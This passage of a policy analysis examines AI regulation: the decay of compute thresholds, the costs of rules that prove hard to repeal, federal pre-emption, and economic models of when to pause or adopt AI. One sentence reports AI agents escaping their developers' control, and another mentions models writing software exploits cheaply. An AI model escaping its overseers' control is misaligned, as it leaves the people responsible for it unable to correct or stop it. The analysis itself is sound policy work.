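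Proposals for international agreements would go further and ban the largest training runs. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which specify thresholds. The strictest would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, and the two most permissive only those above 10^27.

### How fast a threshold decays

Suppose that a capability takes 10^26 operations to train today, and that better algorithms reduce this by a factor of k each year. After t years, a developer will need

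10^26 / k^t

operations. The table gives the result for four values of k.

| k | Operations needed after one year | Operations needed after three years | Time until a tenth of the compute is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 × 10^25 | 4 × 10^24 | 25 months |
| 6 | 2 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^23 | 15 months |
| 16 | 6 × 10^24 | 2 × 10^22 | 10 months |
| 60 | 2 × 10^24 | 5 × 10^20 | 7 months |

If a capability needs 10^26 operations today, the next improvement in algorithms will bring it below the American thresholds. The last column shows how long it will take to fall below the EU's. The treaty proposals range from 10^24 to 10^27, a factor of a thousand, or about six years of algorithmic progress at k = 3 and two and a half years at k = 16.

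The rate in the bottom row may be right for some capabilities over a year or so, but it probably cannot last for three years. If it did, someone could reproduce one of today's frontier models with well under a hundredth of the compute that OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020.

### Where the rates come from

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) reports the lowest rate. It draws on more than 200 evaluations of how well language models from 2012 to 2023 predicted text in two standard collections. The compute needed for a given score halved about every eight months, a nearly threefold reduction per year. The 95% confidence interval is 5 to 14 months, or about 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold a year. The estimate covers only pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training, so it excludes any gains from later fine-tuning.

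Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates that the yearly reduction is severalfold, possibly tenfold or more. The sixfold rate in the table is a middle value in that range. The paper warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change certain estimates by nearly a factor of ten. It also suggests that most of the progress may come from better data, not better algorithms.

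The two highest rates come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of extreme risks from AI. The study groups models from 2023 to 2025 by their scores on an index of ten common tests. For each score level, it fits a line through the models that reached that level with less compute than any earlier model. The compute needed falls 16-fold per year by the median of these lines and about 60-fold by a weighted average. The author's best guess is 20-fold, with an 80% confidence interval from 2 to 200.

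As a check, the author compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and did better on the tests, although it was trained with about a tenth of the compute. If that pace continued for a year, the compute needed would fall about 40-fold.

The MIRI estimate is higher partly because it measures how fast others catch up with an existing capability. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* distinguishes this from how much better algorithms improve the frontier itself. Catching up can be faster, since followers know the capability is possible and can train on the leader's answers. The study also includes gains from fine-tuning. The speed of catching up matters more for regulation, because the threshold is supposed to cover anyone who reproduces a dangerous capability.

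The method is fragile, however. The rates for individual levels of the index range from about 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year. Epoch AI researchers who used a similar method got rates from 2-fold to 400-fold, with a median of about 10-fold, and considered it unreliable. A critic on the LessWrong forum objected that developers increasingly tune their models to the tests, and that newer models need less training partly because they do more computing when they answer. The critic also blamed two unusually wasteful models for the result, but withdrew that objection after the author left them out and still got 16-fold and 44-fold. Their predictions for the year to September 2026 ended up fairly close, with the author expecting a 20-fold reduction and the critic about 13-fold.

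There may be no single value of k. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that the gains from better algorithms depend heavily on the scale of training. To match a model that has all the innovations it tested and was trained with only 10^15 operations, an older design needs about 8 times as many operations, a far smaller gap than at large scale. At the scale of 2023, 72% of the measured gains (on a logarithmic scale) came from the move to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* similarly estimates that the transformer reduces the computing power needed by a factor of 10 to 50 at large scale, while some innovations help little or even do harm at small scale.

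If algorithms improve in rare jumps, it is harder to predict how quickly a threshold based on computing power will weaken. The computing power needed to reach a given capability could fall threefold a year on average, yet barely change for three years and then drop 27-fold within months. A legislature that checked its threshold during the quiet period would conclude that the threshold was working well.

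### Other ways to stay below a threshold

Cheaper chips let more people afford the operations needed to train a model, though they do not reduce the number of operations. Pilz and colleagues report that computing power per dollar doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021. Combined with a threefold yearly gain from algorithms, this would make a given capability about 76 times cheaper after three years. GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million to train, and at that rate the same performance would cost about $1.3 million three years later.

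Cheaper chips also weaken thresholds set in dollars. An earlier version of New York's bill, from the New York State Senate, covered a model trained with more than 10^26 operations only if the compute also cost over $100 million. Even without better algorithms, a training run of that size would eventually have cost less than that and fallen outside the law.

Developers can also add compute at inference, when the model runs, instead of during training. For example, the model can reason for longer, or produce many answers and choose the best. *Beyond Training* (2026) estimates that a model that uses more compute at inference might need only 10^24 training operations to reach a capability that takes 10^26 in a model that answers in a single pass. It finds that every existing threshold regime counts training compute and none attaches duties to inference. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*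 (2025) proposes a weighted sum of the logarithms of training and inference compute. But a developer cannot always know how long its customers will let a model run, especially after publishing the weights.

Users must pay for inference every time they run a model, which may make some misuse too expensive. But the cost can be very low. The MIRI study cites research in which language models produced working exploits for software flaws at about $24 each.

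Distillation, which trains a model on another model's answers, is another way to save compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that it could keep capable models below the thresholds. California and New York count later fine-tuning, so a company cannot escape the thresholds by dividing its training into stages. But neither state's definition mentions the compute that went into the model supplying the answers. The earlier New York bill covered models distilled from a frontier model, but the final version, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, omits that part of the definition.

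Distillation is less of a problem for a regulator who wants to know what is coming. If a small model got its abilities from a larger one, someone had to train the larger one first, and that training run was probably above the threshold.

A developer might also spread one training run over many sites. The threshold still applies because the number of operations stays the same, but the authorities may find the run harder to notice without a single large data centre. Sastry and colleagues explain that developers usually keep their chips together because communication over long distances is inefficient. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes a forecast that training will use "less, cheaper, and more decentralized compute" each year.

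Some dangerous models may never come near a threshold. DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took only about 10^20 operations to train. Pilz and colleagues warn that similar tools could help someone develop biological weapons.

### The largest developers' head start

Better algorithms help large developers as well as small ones. Pilz and colleagues distinguish between an access effect, in which a given capability becomes cheaper, and a performance effect, in which a given budget buys better performance. In their example, a large company is the first to train a model with some new capability. As efficiency improves, a medium-sized company can train one too, and eventually an individual can. By then, the large company has a much better model.

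The gap between the largest developers and the rest can even widen. Pilz and colleagues note that investment in training grew thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021, mostly at the largest developers. They also note that these developers keep more of their algorithms secret than they used to. If some algorithms help only at large scale, developers with large clusters gain a further advantage.

New dangerous capabilities will therefore probably appear first in the models of a few large developers, whom a compute threshold still covers. Pilz and colleagues use the term "critical period" for the time before such a capability reaches malicious or irresponsible users. A government can use this period to test how dangerous the capability is and to prepare defences, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA.

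The formula gives a rough estimate of this period's length. A developer with a hundredth of the leader's compute needs twice the time shown in the last column of the table to reach the same capability, which is about four years at k = 3 and just over one year at k = 60. In practice the period may be much shorter, because many followers have far more than a hundredth of the leader's compute, and open models already trail closed ones by only 4 to 10 months on most estimates. The period also ends immediately if the leader publishes the model's weights.

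A head start also helps little if the developer does not notice what its model can do, or if attacking is much easier than defending. In an example from Pilz and colleagues, someone uses a fairly weak protein model to design a toxic agent, and even a much stronger model may not find a cure. They therefore expect oversight of the largest developers to address the most severe risks "at least for a time".

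### Changing the threshold or replacing it

A legislature can lower its threshold as algorithms improve. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the law's definition of a frontier model, though it cannot make the change itself. The legislature wrote in the law that models that come from smaller companies or are behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that more legislation may then be needed.

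But to keep up with a threefold yearly gain, California would have to lower its threshold to about 4 × 10^24 operations after three years, less than OpenAI used for GPT-4. The law would then apply to many companies that are nowhere near the frontier, and most of their models would be harmless. Hooker, quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, calls fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" because the relationship between compute and risk keeps changing.

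Testing models for dangerous capabilities would avoid this problem, because it doesn't depend on how much compute they took to train. However, the results come only after training, when someone could already steal the model or the developer could already be using it internally. A regulator also needs a way to choose which of many thousands of models to test. Compute works fairly well for this as long as the most dangerous models are also among the largest.

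Regulation could also depend on a company's revenue, which better algorithms do not change. In California and New York, however, the $500 million revenue test applies only to companies that have trained a model above 10^26 operations. It exempts small developers from the heavier duties but does not cover a rich company whose models fall below the compute threshold. A test based on revenue alone would still cover the leading American developers, but it would miss a small group that had learned to train a dangerous model cheaply.

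### Why the decay matters for timing

How long a compute threshold stays useful depends on its purpose. If a government wants to oversee whoever is at the frontier, a threshold of 10^26 may work for a long time, because the largest developers keep using more compute. The main problem is that it will gradually cover ordinary models too. If the government wants to control a particular capability, the threshold will eventually miss most of the models that have it. This increases b, the chance that the legal instrument no longer works when the government needs it.

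Suppose a legislature is worried about a capability that needs 10^27 operations today, and begins work on a law with a threshold of 10^26. If the operations needed fall by a factor of 3 each year (k = 3), developers will be able to build a model with that capability and stay below the threshold after 25 months. If the law takes two years to pass, it will cover the capability for about one month. At k = 16, developers will be able to stay below the threshold after 10 months, which is 14 months before the law takes effect. A threshold of 10^25 would add 25 months in the first case and 10 in the second, but it would also cover more harmless models.

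The option to regulate through compute loses value each year as algorithms improve, which is a reason to use it early. But algorithms keep improving after the law passes, so acting early gives the government longer but still temporary control over the capability. This period of control is worth having if the government uses it to prepare defences, or if the rule imposes little burden.

Uncertainty about k is a reason to delay expensive investments. Sastry and colleagues discuss chips that can enforce rules remotely and an international registry of AI chips, both of which would involve large sunk costs. At k = 3 such a system could restrict access to a dangerous capability for several years, but at k = 60 it might be useless for that purpose soon after completion. A duty to report training compute is much cheaper, and it would help governments estimate k. Outsiders currently have to estimate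 the compute behind many leading models, because developers such as OpenAI have stopped publishing it.

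## How hard AI rules are to undo, and what delay loses for good

A compute threshold may stop working too soon, but critics of early regulation worry more that a rule will stay in force after it has stopped being useful. In the release example, r stands for this risk. Even if r is zero, a premature rule can cause losses that remain after repeal.

### Four losses that remain after repeal

Companies cannot recover what they have spent on compliance, which can also make repeal less attractive. Suppose a testing law costs companies $80 million to set up and $5 million a year to follow, and prevents $6 million of harm a year. A legislature should not adopt it, because $80 million is too much to pay for a net gain of $1 million a year. But once companies have spent the $80 million, repeal would save $5 million a year and allow $6 million of harm a year, so the legislature should keep the law.

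A rule can also shape the market around the companies that already exist. A compliance department that costs $5 million takes 1% of the revenue of a company that earns $500 million, and half the revenue of one that earns $10 million. Some small companies will therefore never start, and repealing the rule does not bring them back. Established companies may also defend the rule because it forces new rivals to spend the same amount. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that laws written for a particular technology tend to entrench incumbents, and prefers the general principles of the common law. California and New York avoid part of the problem by exempting smaller companies from their heaviest duties.

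Some technical paths may never be tried. If a rule favours one design, engineers gain experience with it and improve it, and the alternatives look worse every year. Bryan and Teodoridis (2024), in *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI*, give the example of a limit on the size of models. Such a limit might prevent some dangerous models. But there is growing evidence that more complex models are easier to understand and to align with their users' intentions, so the limit could also block a solution to the problem it was meant to solve.

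Finally, some benefits arrive too late. If a rule delays a medical treatment by two years, people who die in those two years gain nothing when the government lifts the rule.

### Implants, tankers and reactors

Medical implants provide some of the best evidence that legal risk can reduce innovation. Around 1990, patients whose jaw implants had failed sued the companies that supplied the materials, because the manufacturer had gone bankrupt. Large suppliers of polymers earned little from implants and faced huge legal costs, so several stopped selling to the makers of permanent implants. *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2022) compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices before and after this change. Implant patents fell by about a third relative to the others, while the suppliers' patenting of polymers did not fall significantly.

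Congress did not shield the suppliers from most such claims until 1998, so relief took most of a decade. Patents are an imperfect measure of what patients lost, since some of the missing implants might have been useless or harmful. But the study gives legislators reason to be cautious about making one company responsible for what another does with its product. California's vetoed SB 1047, for instance, would have placed duties on companies that provide computing power as well as on developers, according to R Street Institute's *Newsom Backtracks on AI Rules*.

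After the Exxon Valdez spill in Alaska, Congress prescribed a design for oil tankers. The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 required new tankers to have two hulls, and owners of single-hull tankers had to convert or retire them by 2015. The Coast Guard could recommend equivalent designs, but after three comparative reports it had recommended none, even though the mid-deck tanker was more effective than the double hull in violent accidents. International rules allow equivalents, but Dikos and Sgouridis explain in *Double Hull Phase-In in the Maritime Industry* that shipowners all build double hulls because they want access to American ports.

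Dikos and Sgouridis use Pindyck's model to calculate how large the mandate's benefits had to be to justify giving up the option to wait. If pollution varies gradually, the benefits must be between 2.59 and 10.18 times the costs, depending on how much oil is already in the sea. If oil also arrives in rare, large accidents, the required ratio falls to 2.16. They put no dollar figure on the designs that nobody built. They conclude that the mandate was a step in the right direction, though perhaps not the best policy.

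These numbers are not very reliable. Brown and Savage earlier estimated that the benefits would be at most 46% of the costs even if the law prevented every spill. If they are right, the mandate would fail the easier test too. Yet in the simplest version of Dikos and Sgouridis's model, immediate adoption is favored by more than fifteen to one, partly because this version counts the damage from a spilled ton again every year that the oil remains. Dikos and Sgouridis's study is therefore better evidence that a mandate can shut out other designs than of how much this costs. Its finding about rare accidents may matter more for AI, where the harms people fear most would also come as sudden disasters.

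Nuclear power is a longer-lasting case. In the 1950s engineers were researching dozens of types of reactor. Bryan and Teodoridis write that by 1962 the US Atomic Energy Commission had begun to accept only applications for "proven reactor concepts". Safety rules came to favour the same types. Light-water reactors, which use ordinary water as a coolant, went on to dominate the world market, although experts at the time did not consider them the most promising for either efficiency or safety. Developers are only now returning to alternatives such as molten salt reactors.

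Researchers disagree about how much of this was due to regulation. Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, mainly credits the US Navy, which gave light-water reactors a head start over rival civilian designs by developing them for submarines. If he is right, relaxing the rules in 1970 might have changed little, because suppliers and engineers already had years of experience with one design. Governments can therefore close off alternative technologies through purchasing as well as through bans.

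### What happened when governments changed their minds about AI

President Biden's 2023 executive order, which required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations, was the easiest AI rule to undo. President Trump revoked it on his first day in office, in January 2025, without needing a vote in Congress. But the government's institute for testing AI models continued under a new name, CAISI. The 10^26 threshold also appears in the laws of California and New York and in China's draft export controls, where revoking the order cannot remove it.

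The revocation is also weak evidence about whether governments drop rules that prove unnecessary, because Trump's party had promised it before the election and nobody had yet shown whether the reporting duty was useful. Any new president can easily cancel a rule like this one, whether or not it is useful.

The EU and Colorado loosened laws that legislatures had passed, which is normally harder. In July 2026, the EU postponed its duties on high-risk systems but kept those on general-purpose models, which already applied. Colorado's AI Act was due to take effect in February 2026. The legislature first postponed it to the end of June and then, in May, replaced it with a lighter law, so companies never had to comply with the original. New York likewise amended its RAISE Act before it took effect.

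This is weak evidence about repealing a rule that is already in force. Before a rule takes effect, companies have spent only part of the money needed to comply, agencies have hired few staff, and no auditors depend on the rule for their income. The people it would protect do not yet rely on it. Legislators can also postpone a rule without admitting that it was a mistake. The executive order was the only one of these rules that a government removed after companies had begun to comply, and it was not a statute.

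California has so far only moved towards more regulation. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 and signed SB 53, a narrower transparency law, a year later. In September 2026 he signed two bills on independent organisations that verify AI systems, then issued an order to speed up their implementation. OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed both bills, according to Ya Libnan's *Newsom’s big AI swings put 2028 in focus* (2026). The order moved the start of the state's AI auditor registry from January 2029 to December 2027, according to RedState's *Newsom's Latest Empty Gesture* (2026). It also revived parts of the vetoed bill, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

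On 1 December, Newsom announced another order that would let agencies start preparing for AI laws the legislature has not passed. Wolffe (2026), in *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI*, reports that four lawmakers have drafted bills based on an 85-page report from Newsom's administration. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has called the report a starting point and wants to add independent verification and "real shutdown authority". Early preparation would shorten the delay between a law's passage and its enforcement, but the state would spend money preparing for rules that may never pass.

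California's experience shows that rejecting a rule can be easy to reverse. The state had a narrower law about a year after the veto, and two years after the veto it was reconsidering the stricter provisions. However, neither the later laws nor the new orders can recall any open-weight models that developers published in the meantime. California's experience does not prove that its rules are hard to repeal, because the state tightened them amid alarm over AI agents that had escaped their developers' control, and it has had no clear evidence that a rule was unnecessary.

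### Overriding state laws

Some opponents of AI rules want the federal government to override, or pre-empt, state laws. After attempts to pass a moratorium on state AI laws failed in Congress, Trump issued an executive order in December 2025 that sought to pre-empt those laws. The California State Senate's *Trump’s AI Order Provokes Pushback from California Officials and Consumer Advocates* cites a Stanford count showing that California had passed 42 AI laws in a decade, more than any other state.

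Supporters of a federal moratorium on state AI laws argue that companies cannot easily comply with dozens of different laws. National Law Review's *The Perils of Premature AI Regulation* (2025) compares hasty state rules to sea walls that block the natural flow of water. Schneier on Security's *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* replies that AI companies and their investors have promoted the compliance argument because it serves their interests. Both sides may be right, since one national rule could save companies a lot of money whatever their motives.

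But pre-emption removes existing state rules and also prevents states from passing new ones when evidence of harm appears. In the release example, this raises the chance that a government has the evidence and does not act. Allowing the release was worth about 7.7 when each of the three obstacles to withdrawing a harmful model had a probability of 15%. If pre-emption raised the chance of inaction from 15% to 50%, the value would fall to about 6.2. Pre-emption would thus weaken the case for releasing models early, which is probably not what its supporters intend.

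How easily pre-emption can be undone also depends on its form. The next president can revoke Trump's order as easily as Trump revoked Biden's. A permanent federal statute would be as hard to repeal as any other, and companies that had planned around it would oppose repeal. A federal law that replaced state rules with a national standard would preserve more options than one that only removed them, provided Congress could update the standard.

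### Cochrane's case for reacting later

In July 2026, sixteen Nobel laureates and many other economists and AI researchers signed a statement warning of an economic transformation larger than the Industrial Revolution. They called for guardrails and institutions to steer AI towards helping people. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) names Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham as the organisers. Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) quotes John Cochrane, an economist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, objecting that policymakers would be acting "before they have any idea what they're doing".

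Cochrane gave his reasons in a podcast for the Cato Institute. He thinks that anyone who proposes a rule should first identify a market failure, then show that the rule would correct it, and consider how the regulator might fail. In his view, the signatories had done none of this. He expects AI to create more jobs than it destroys, as earlier technologies did, and says that governments can respond to problems "in real time if and when they occur". He points out that nobody told Orville Wright how to set his flaps, although early aeroplanes were dangerous, and that people made flying safer as they discovered what went wrong.

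He particularly opposes requiring a regulator's approval before a release. Chatbots are a means of communication, so he expects officials to use that power for censorship, for example by checking what a model says about a disputed election. He also suspects the motives of AI companies that ask for regulation, because a company that has spent $100 billion on a model that will soon be out of date has a strong reason to keep competitors out. His examples of lasting damage are nuclear power and genetically modified food, which he says vague fears held back for a generation.

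One reply is Korinek's argument, reported in finanzen.at's *KI als Risiko für Jobs und Wohlstand?* (2026), that steam power, electricity and computers gave societies decades to adapt, whereas AI may give them only a few years. Supporters of intervention also point to the Great Depression, climate change and social media as cases where governments did too little, according to The National's *AI poses many risks, but is government regulation the best tool* (2026).

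The economists Bryan and Teodoridis describe a market failure of the kind Cochrane asks for. Companies that are not liable for harm may race to release unsafe products, because they gain from being first and other people bear much of the damage. Bryan and Teodoridis mostly prefer liability to bans when the risks are uncertain, and would restrict developers in advance only for specific harms that are foreseeable and preventable. Their position is fairly close to Cochrane's, though it accepts some early rules.

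Cochrane's argument works best for job losses, which governments can observe and partly compensate for, and less well for harms that are hard to reverse. Engineers could ground an unsafe aeroplane while they worked out why it had crashed, but nobody can withdraw every copy of an open-weight model after its release. Cochrane considers the unknown risks of AI much more important than job losses. His warning about censorship is a good argument against letting officials judge a model's answers, but it hardly applies to a duty to report security incidents.

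Waiting could also lead to worse rules. Anton Leicht, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, argues that regulation is inevitable and that delay will produce worse policy, according to Faster, Please!'s *Regulate AI now—or else?*. The tanker rules are consistent with his argument. New rules followed each of the eight major spills that Dikos and Sgouridis list between 1969 and 2002, and the Exxon Valdez spill led to a law that prescribed a single tanker design. AI rules written after a disaster may be both stricter and harder to repeal.

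### Deaths during a delay

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) counts the people who die while superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, is delayed. About 62 million people die each year, and superintelligence might cure most of what kills them, including ageing. Bostrom therefore compares developing it to a risky operation on a patient who will otherwise die.

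He starts with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If a successful launch gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Let x be the probability that the launch kills everyone. Launching then increases life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true whenever x is below 97%. If success added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33%.

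Waiting becomes more attractive if researchers can use the time to make the launch safer. Let m0 be the yearly risk of death before a successful launch and m1 the risk afterwards, and let the probability of catastrophe fall at a constant rate g. It follows that the best time to launch is when this probability has fallen to

(m0 − m1)/(m0 + g)

Until then, another year of safety work saves more expected life than people lose by dying before the launch. The table gives the best waiting time in years, calculated from this formula with m0 = 1/40 and m1 = 1/1,400.

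| Yearly fall in the risk | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| 10% | 0.7 | 9.4 | 14 |
| 50% | 2.6 | 3.9 | 4.6 |
| 90% | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.9 |

Bostrom finds that the best delay before launch is typically less than ten years. Very slow progress on safety is usually a reason to launch early because waiting achieves little, while very fast progress means a short wait is enough. The best delay is longer for people who care less about the distant future and shorter for those who expect a better quality of life after the launch. In many cases he favours developing the capability quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment.

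The most important objection is that Bostrom considers only people who are already alive. Human extinction would also prevent all future generations from existing, and anyone who gives weight to them will accept a much longer delay. Bostrom acknowledges this in a preface to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, where he warns readers not to fixate on the numbers and says that other important factors would affect the best timing overall. A commenter complained that he should have made clearer how much depends on counting only existing people, and another reader replied that the paper's subtitle states this assumption. Bostrom thinks the possible gains outweigh even a fairly large risk of extinction. As Haggstrom points out, he has not come to think extinction is unlikely.

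The simple version of the model also exaggerates how many people die in the first few years. If people face a constant risk of death and live another 40 years on average, 2.5% of them die each year, but the actual 170,000 deaths a day amount to about 0.8% of the world's population a year. With the lower death rate, the best delay for an initial risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year would be about 11 years instead of eight months. Eleven years is an overestimate, because the death rate of people alive today will rise as they age, but the true answer could easily be several years.

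Bostrom's argument applies mainly to a long pause in developing the most advanced systems. Most AI rules would lead to far fewer than 170,000 deaths a day. A three-month hold on a chatbot would lead to deaths only if it delayed a medical discovery, and the developer could still let medical researchers use the model during the hold.

For such a pause, r matters a great deal. In Bostrom's model, a one-in-five chance that a pause never ends is almost as bad for people alive today as a one-in-five chance that the launch kills everyone, since either way they miss out on the 1,400 years. He therefore warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good.

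### How likely each kind of rule is to get stuck

Nobody has measured r for AI rules, and the few cases so far allow only rough judgements. The table applies to rules already in force, and r is probably lower for each rule before it takes effect.

| Kind of rule | What could keep it in place | Likely r | Loss if it gets stuck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order | Little, once a president opposes it | Low | Depends on the order |
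| Reporting duty | Low cost, so few people push for repeal | Fairly high | Small |
| Required audits | Auditors and companies that have already paid | Fairly high | Moderate |
| Licensing | Licence holders, and mistakes that nobody sees | High | Large |
| Shutdown power held in reserve | Reluctance to give up a safeguard | High | Small unless a government misuses it |
| Pause | Failure to agree on the conditions for ending it | Depends on how it ends | Very large |
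| Liability | Court precedents and lawyers who depend on them | Moderate | Moderate, but possibly large for suppliers |

A high r matters little if the rule does little harm while it is in place. Suppose, on the scale of the release example, that a reporting duty loses 0.1 per period and has a 90% chance of staying in place when it is no longer needed. Its expected loss is 0.09. A hold on release with only a 20% chance of getting stuck has an expected loss of 1.6, because a stuck hold would forgo the 8 gained by releasing a model after learning the truth.

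The value of r can determine whether a licence refusal or a pause is the better choice. If s and q are both 0.8, a hold is better than allowing the release only if r is below about 27%. A pause that ends on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it could well meet that condition. A licensing system like the one for reactors probably would not, because companies with approved designs would have good reason to oppose changing it.

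## Where information about AI's harms comes from

In the release example, a hold is worthwhile only if q, the chance that the truth about harm is known before the second period, is high enough. Some economists who have modelled AI regulation assume that this knowledge comes with time (learning by waiting), while others assume that it comes only from use (learning by doing). The two assumptions can lead to opposite advice.

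### When time alone reveals the danger

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, an outcome they call a disaster. A disaster does damage in every sector that uses the technology, and it does more damage if the technology has improved more. Some sectors can then switch back, but others cannot. The paper's example is schools, which may be unable to get rid of chatbots even after it is clear that students learn less with them.

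Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming. Let m be the probability that one is, given that none has happened yet, and let L be the yearly rate at which it arrives if it is coming. The rate of change of m is then

−L × m × (1 − m)

The minus sign means that m falls as long as no disaster occurs. Suppose m is 0.5 and L is 0.1 a year. Ten years without a disaster multiply the odds by e^−1, or about 0.37, so the odds fall from 1 to 0.37 and m falls to 0.27. This happens even if no sector uses the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman make this assumption for simplicity, but they consider it reasonable because people can often recognise a potential misuse before a technology is widespread.

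Adoption should therefore be gradual. If every sector switched at once and a disaster followed, many of them would be stuck. If the sectors with the least to lose go first, society gets some of the benefits while it learns. A sector should switch once the extra output it would gain this year exceeds

m × L × h × (the loss from being stuck)

where h is the chance that it cannot switch back and the loss covers all future years. As m falls, more sectors pass this test.

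In their numerical example, the old technology improves by 2% a year and the discount rate is 4%. The initial chance of a disaster is 20%, and if one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. After a disaster, half of the sectors using the new technology would be stuck with it, and the yearly damage would be one to five times a sector's output. The new technology starts out as good as the old one. If it improves by 2.6% a year, full adoption should take about 40 years, and if it improves by 3.8%, almost 60 years. The table, calculated from their formula, shows the best share of sectors to have using the new technology over that time.

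| Years without a disaster | Chance that one is coming | Adoption at 2.6% growth | Adoption at 3.8% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13% | 0% | Under 1% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

Surprisingly, the better technology spreads more slowly after the first two decades. One reason is that the damage in a stuck sector grows with the technology forever. At a 4% discount rate, the present value of that damage is about 71 times its first year's amount if the technology improves by 2.6% a year, and 500 times if it improves by 3.8%. The benefits also grow faster, but most of them then lie in the distant future, so a few years' delay loses only a small part of the total. When the damage is smaller than what the technology produces, faster growth is instead a reason to adopt sooner.

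This result depends heavily on the damage being permanent. If engineers could free a stuck sector after ten years, the figures of 71 and 500 would fall to 9.3 and 9.9, leaving little reason to adopt a faster technology more slowly. Acemoglu and Lensman say the values in their model are hugely uncertain, so their example does not show that AI should take decades to spread.

The example also gives little support to short pauses. An open letter in 2023 called on AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. With L at 5% a year, six months without a disaster would lower the probability that AI is dangerous only from 20% to 19.6%. The letter's signatories wanted to spend the time developing safety protocols, and that work could make a pause worthwhile even if the waiting itself revealed little.

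In this model, private companies adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt it in the wrong order, starting with the sectors where it would do the most harm to society, if it is also most profitable there. A uniform tax on its use slows adoption but cannot correct the order. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until a disaster is unlikely enough, and they compare this with the EU's stricter rules for high-risk uses of AI.

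### When only use reveals the danger

Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, reaches different conclusions because he assumes that people learn about harm only from real use. In his model, the chance of discovering that a technology is harmful equals the share of the economy that has adopted it, so people learn nothing by waiting if no one is using it.

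The model has two periods. Full adoption brings a benefit b in each period, and a harmful technology also does damage d. A gain in the second period counts D times as much as one in the first. Suppose b is 1, d is 4 and D is 0.9. Someone who ignored the possibility of learning would adopt the technology if the probability of harm were below b/d, or 0.25.

If adoption is reversible, it is worth trying the technology at a higher probability than that. At 0.35, full adoption loses 0.4 on average in the first period, because 1 − 0.35 × 4 is −0.4. But everyone then knows the truth. There is a 65% chance that the technology is harmless and brings 1 in the second period, which is worth 0.585 today, so trying it gains 0.185 overall. In general, full adoption is best up to a probability of

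(1 + D) × b / (d + D × b)

which is 0.39 here. Gans's January 2024 draft has a minus sign in the denominator, which would give 0.61, but the payoffs in the draft lead to the plus sign.

If adoption is irreversible, full adoption is best only up to a probability of 0.15, because society could not abandon a harmful technology in the second period. Above that, starting with part of the economy is best. The table shows the best share to adopt in the first period, calculated from the same payoffs.

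| Probability of harm | Ignoring learning | Reversible adoption | Irreversible adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.20 | 100% | 100% | 69% |
| 0.28 | 0% | 100% | 42% |
| 0.35 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 0.45 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With irreversible adoption, the prospect of learning makes an optimist more cautious and a pessimist bolder. At a probability of 0.20, someone who ignored learning would adopt everywhere, but it is better to hold back about a third of the economy in case bad news arrives. At 0.28, someone who ignored learning would not adopt at all, but a partial trial is worth its cost. Above about 0.29, even a trial is too expensive. (The draft's formula puts this limit at 0.33, which also does not follow from its payoffs.)

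Gans compares this with what he calls lab learning, his version of Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption, in which researchers may discover the harm without anyone adopting the technology. Suppose adoption is irreversible and the probability of harm is 0.20. If laboratories would detect more than 37% of harmful technologies by the second period, society should wait for the results before adopting anything. If they would detect fewer, it should adopt everywhere at once. So the case for delay depends on how good the tests are as well as on irreversibility.

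His assumption also changes the value of a trial in the release example. Earlier, the trial was worth 7.6 because releasing the model to a tenth of users was enough to reveal the truth. If that trial has only a 10% chance of revealing the harm, it is worth about 2.7, less than the 4 from releasing the model to everyone. The best trial then covers two thirds of users and is worth only about 4.7. Small trials are therefore much more useful for harms that a few users would notice than for harms that appear only at scale.

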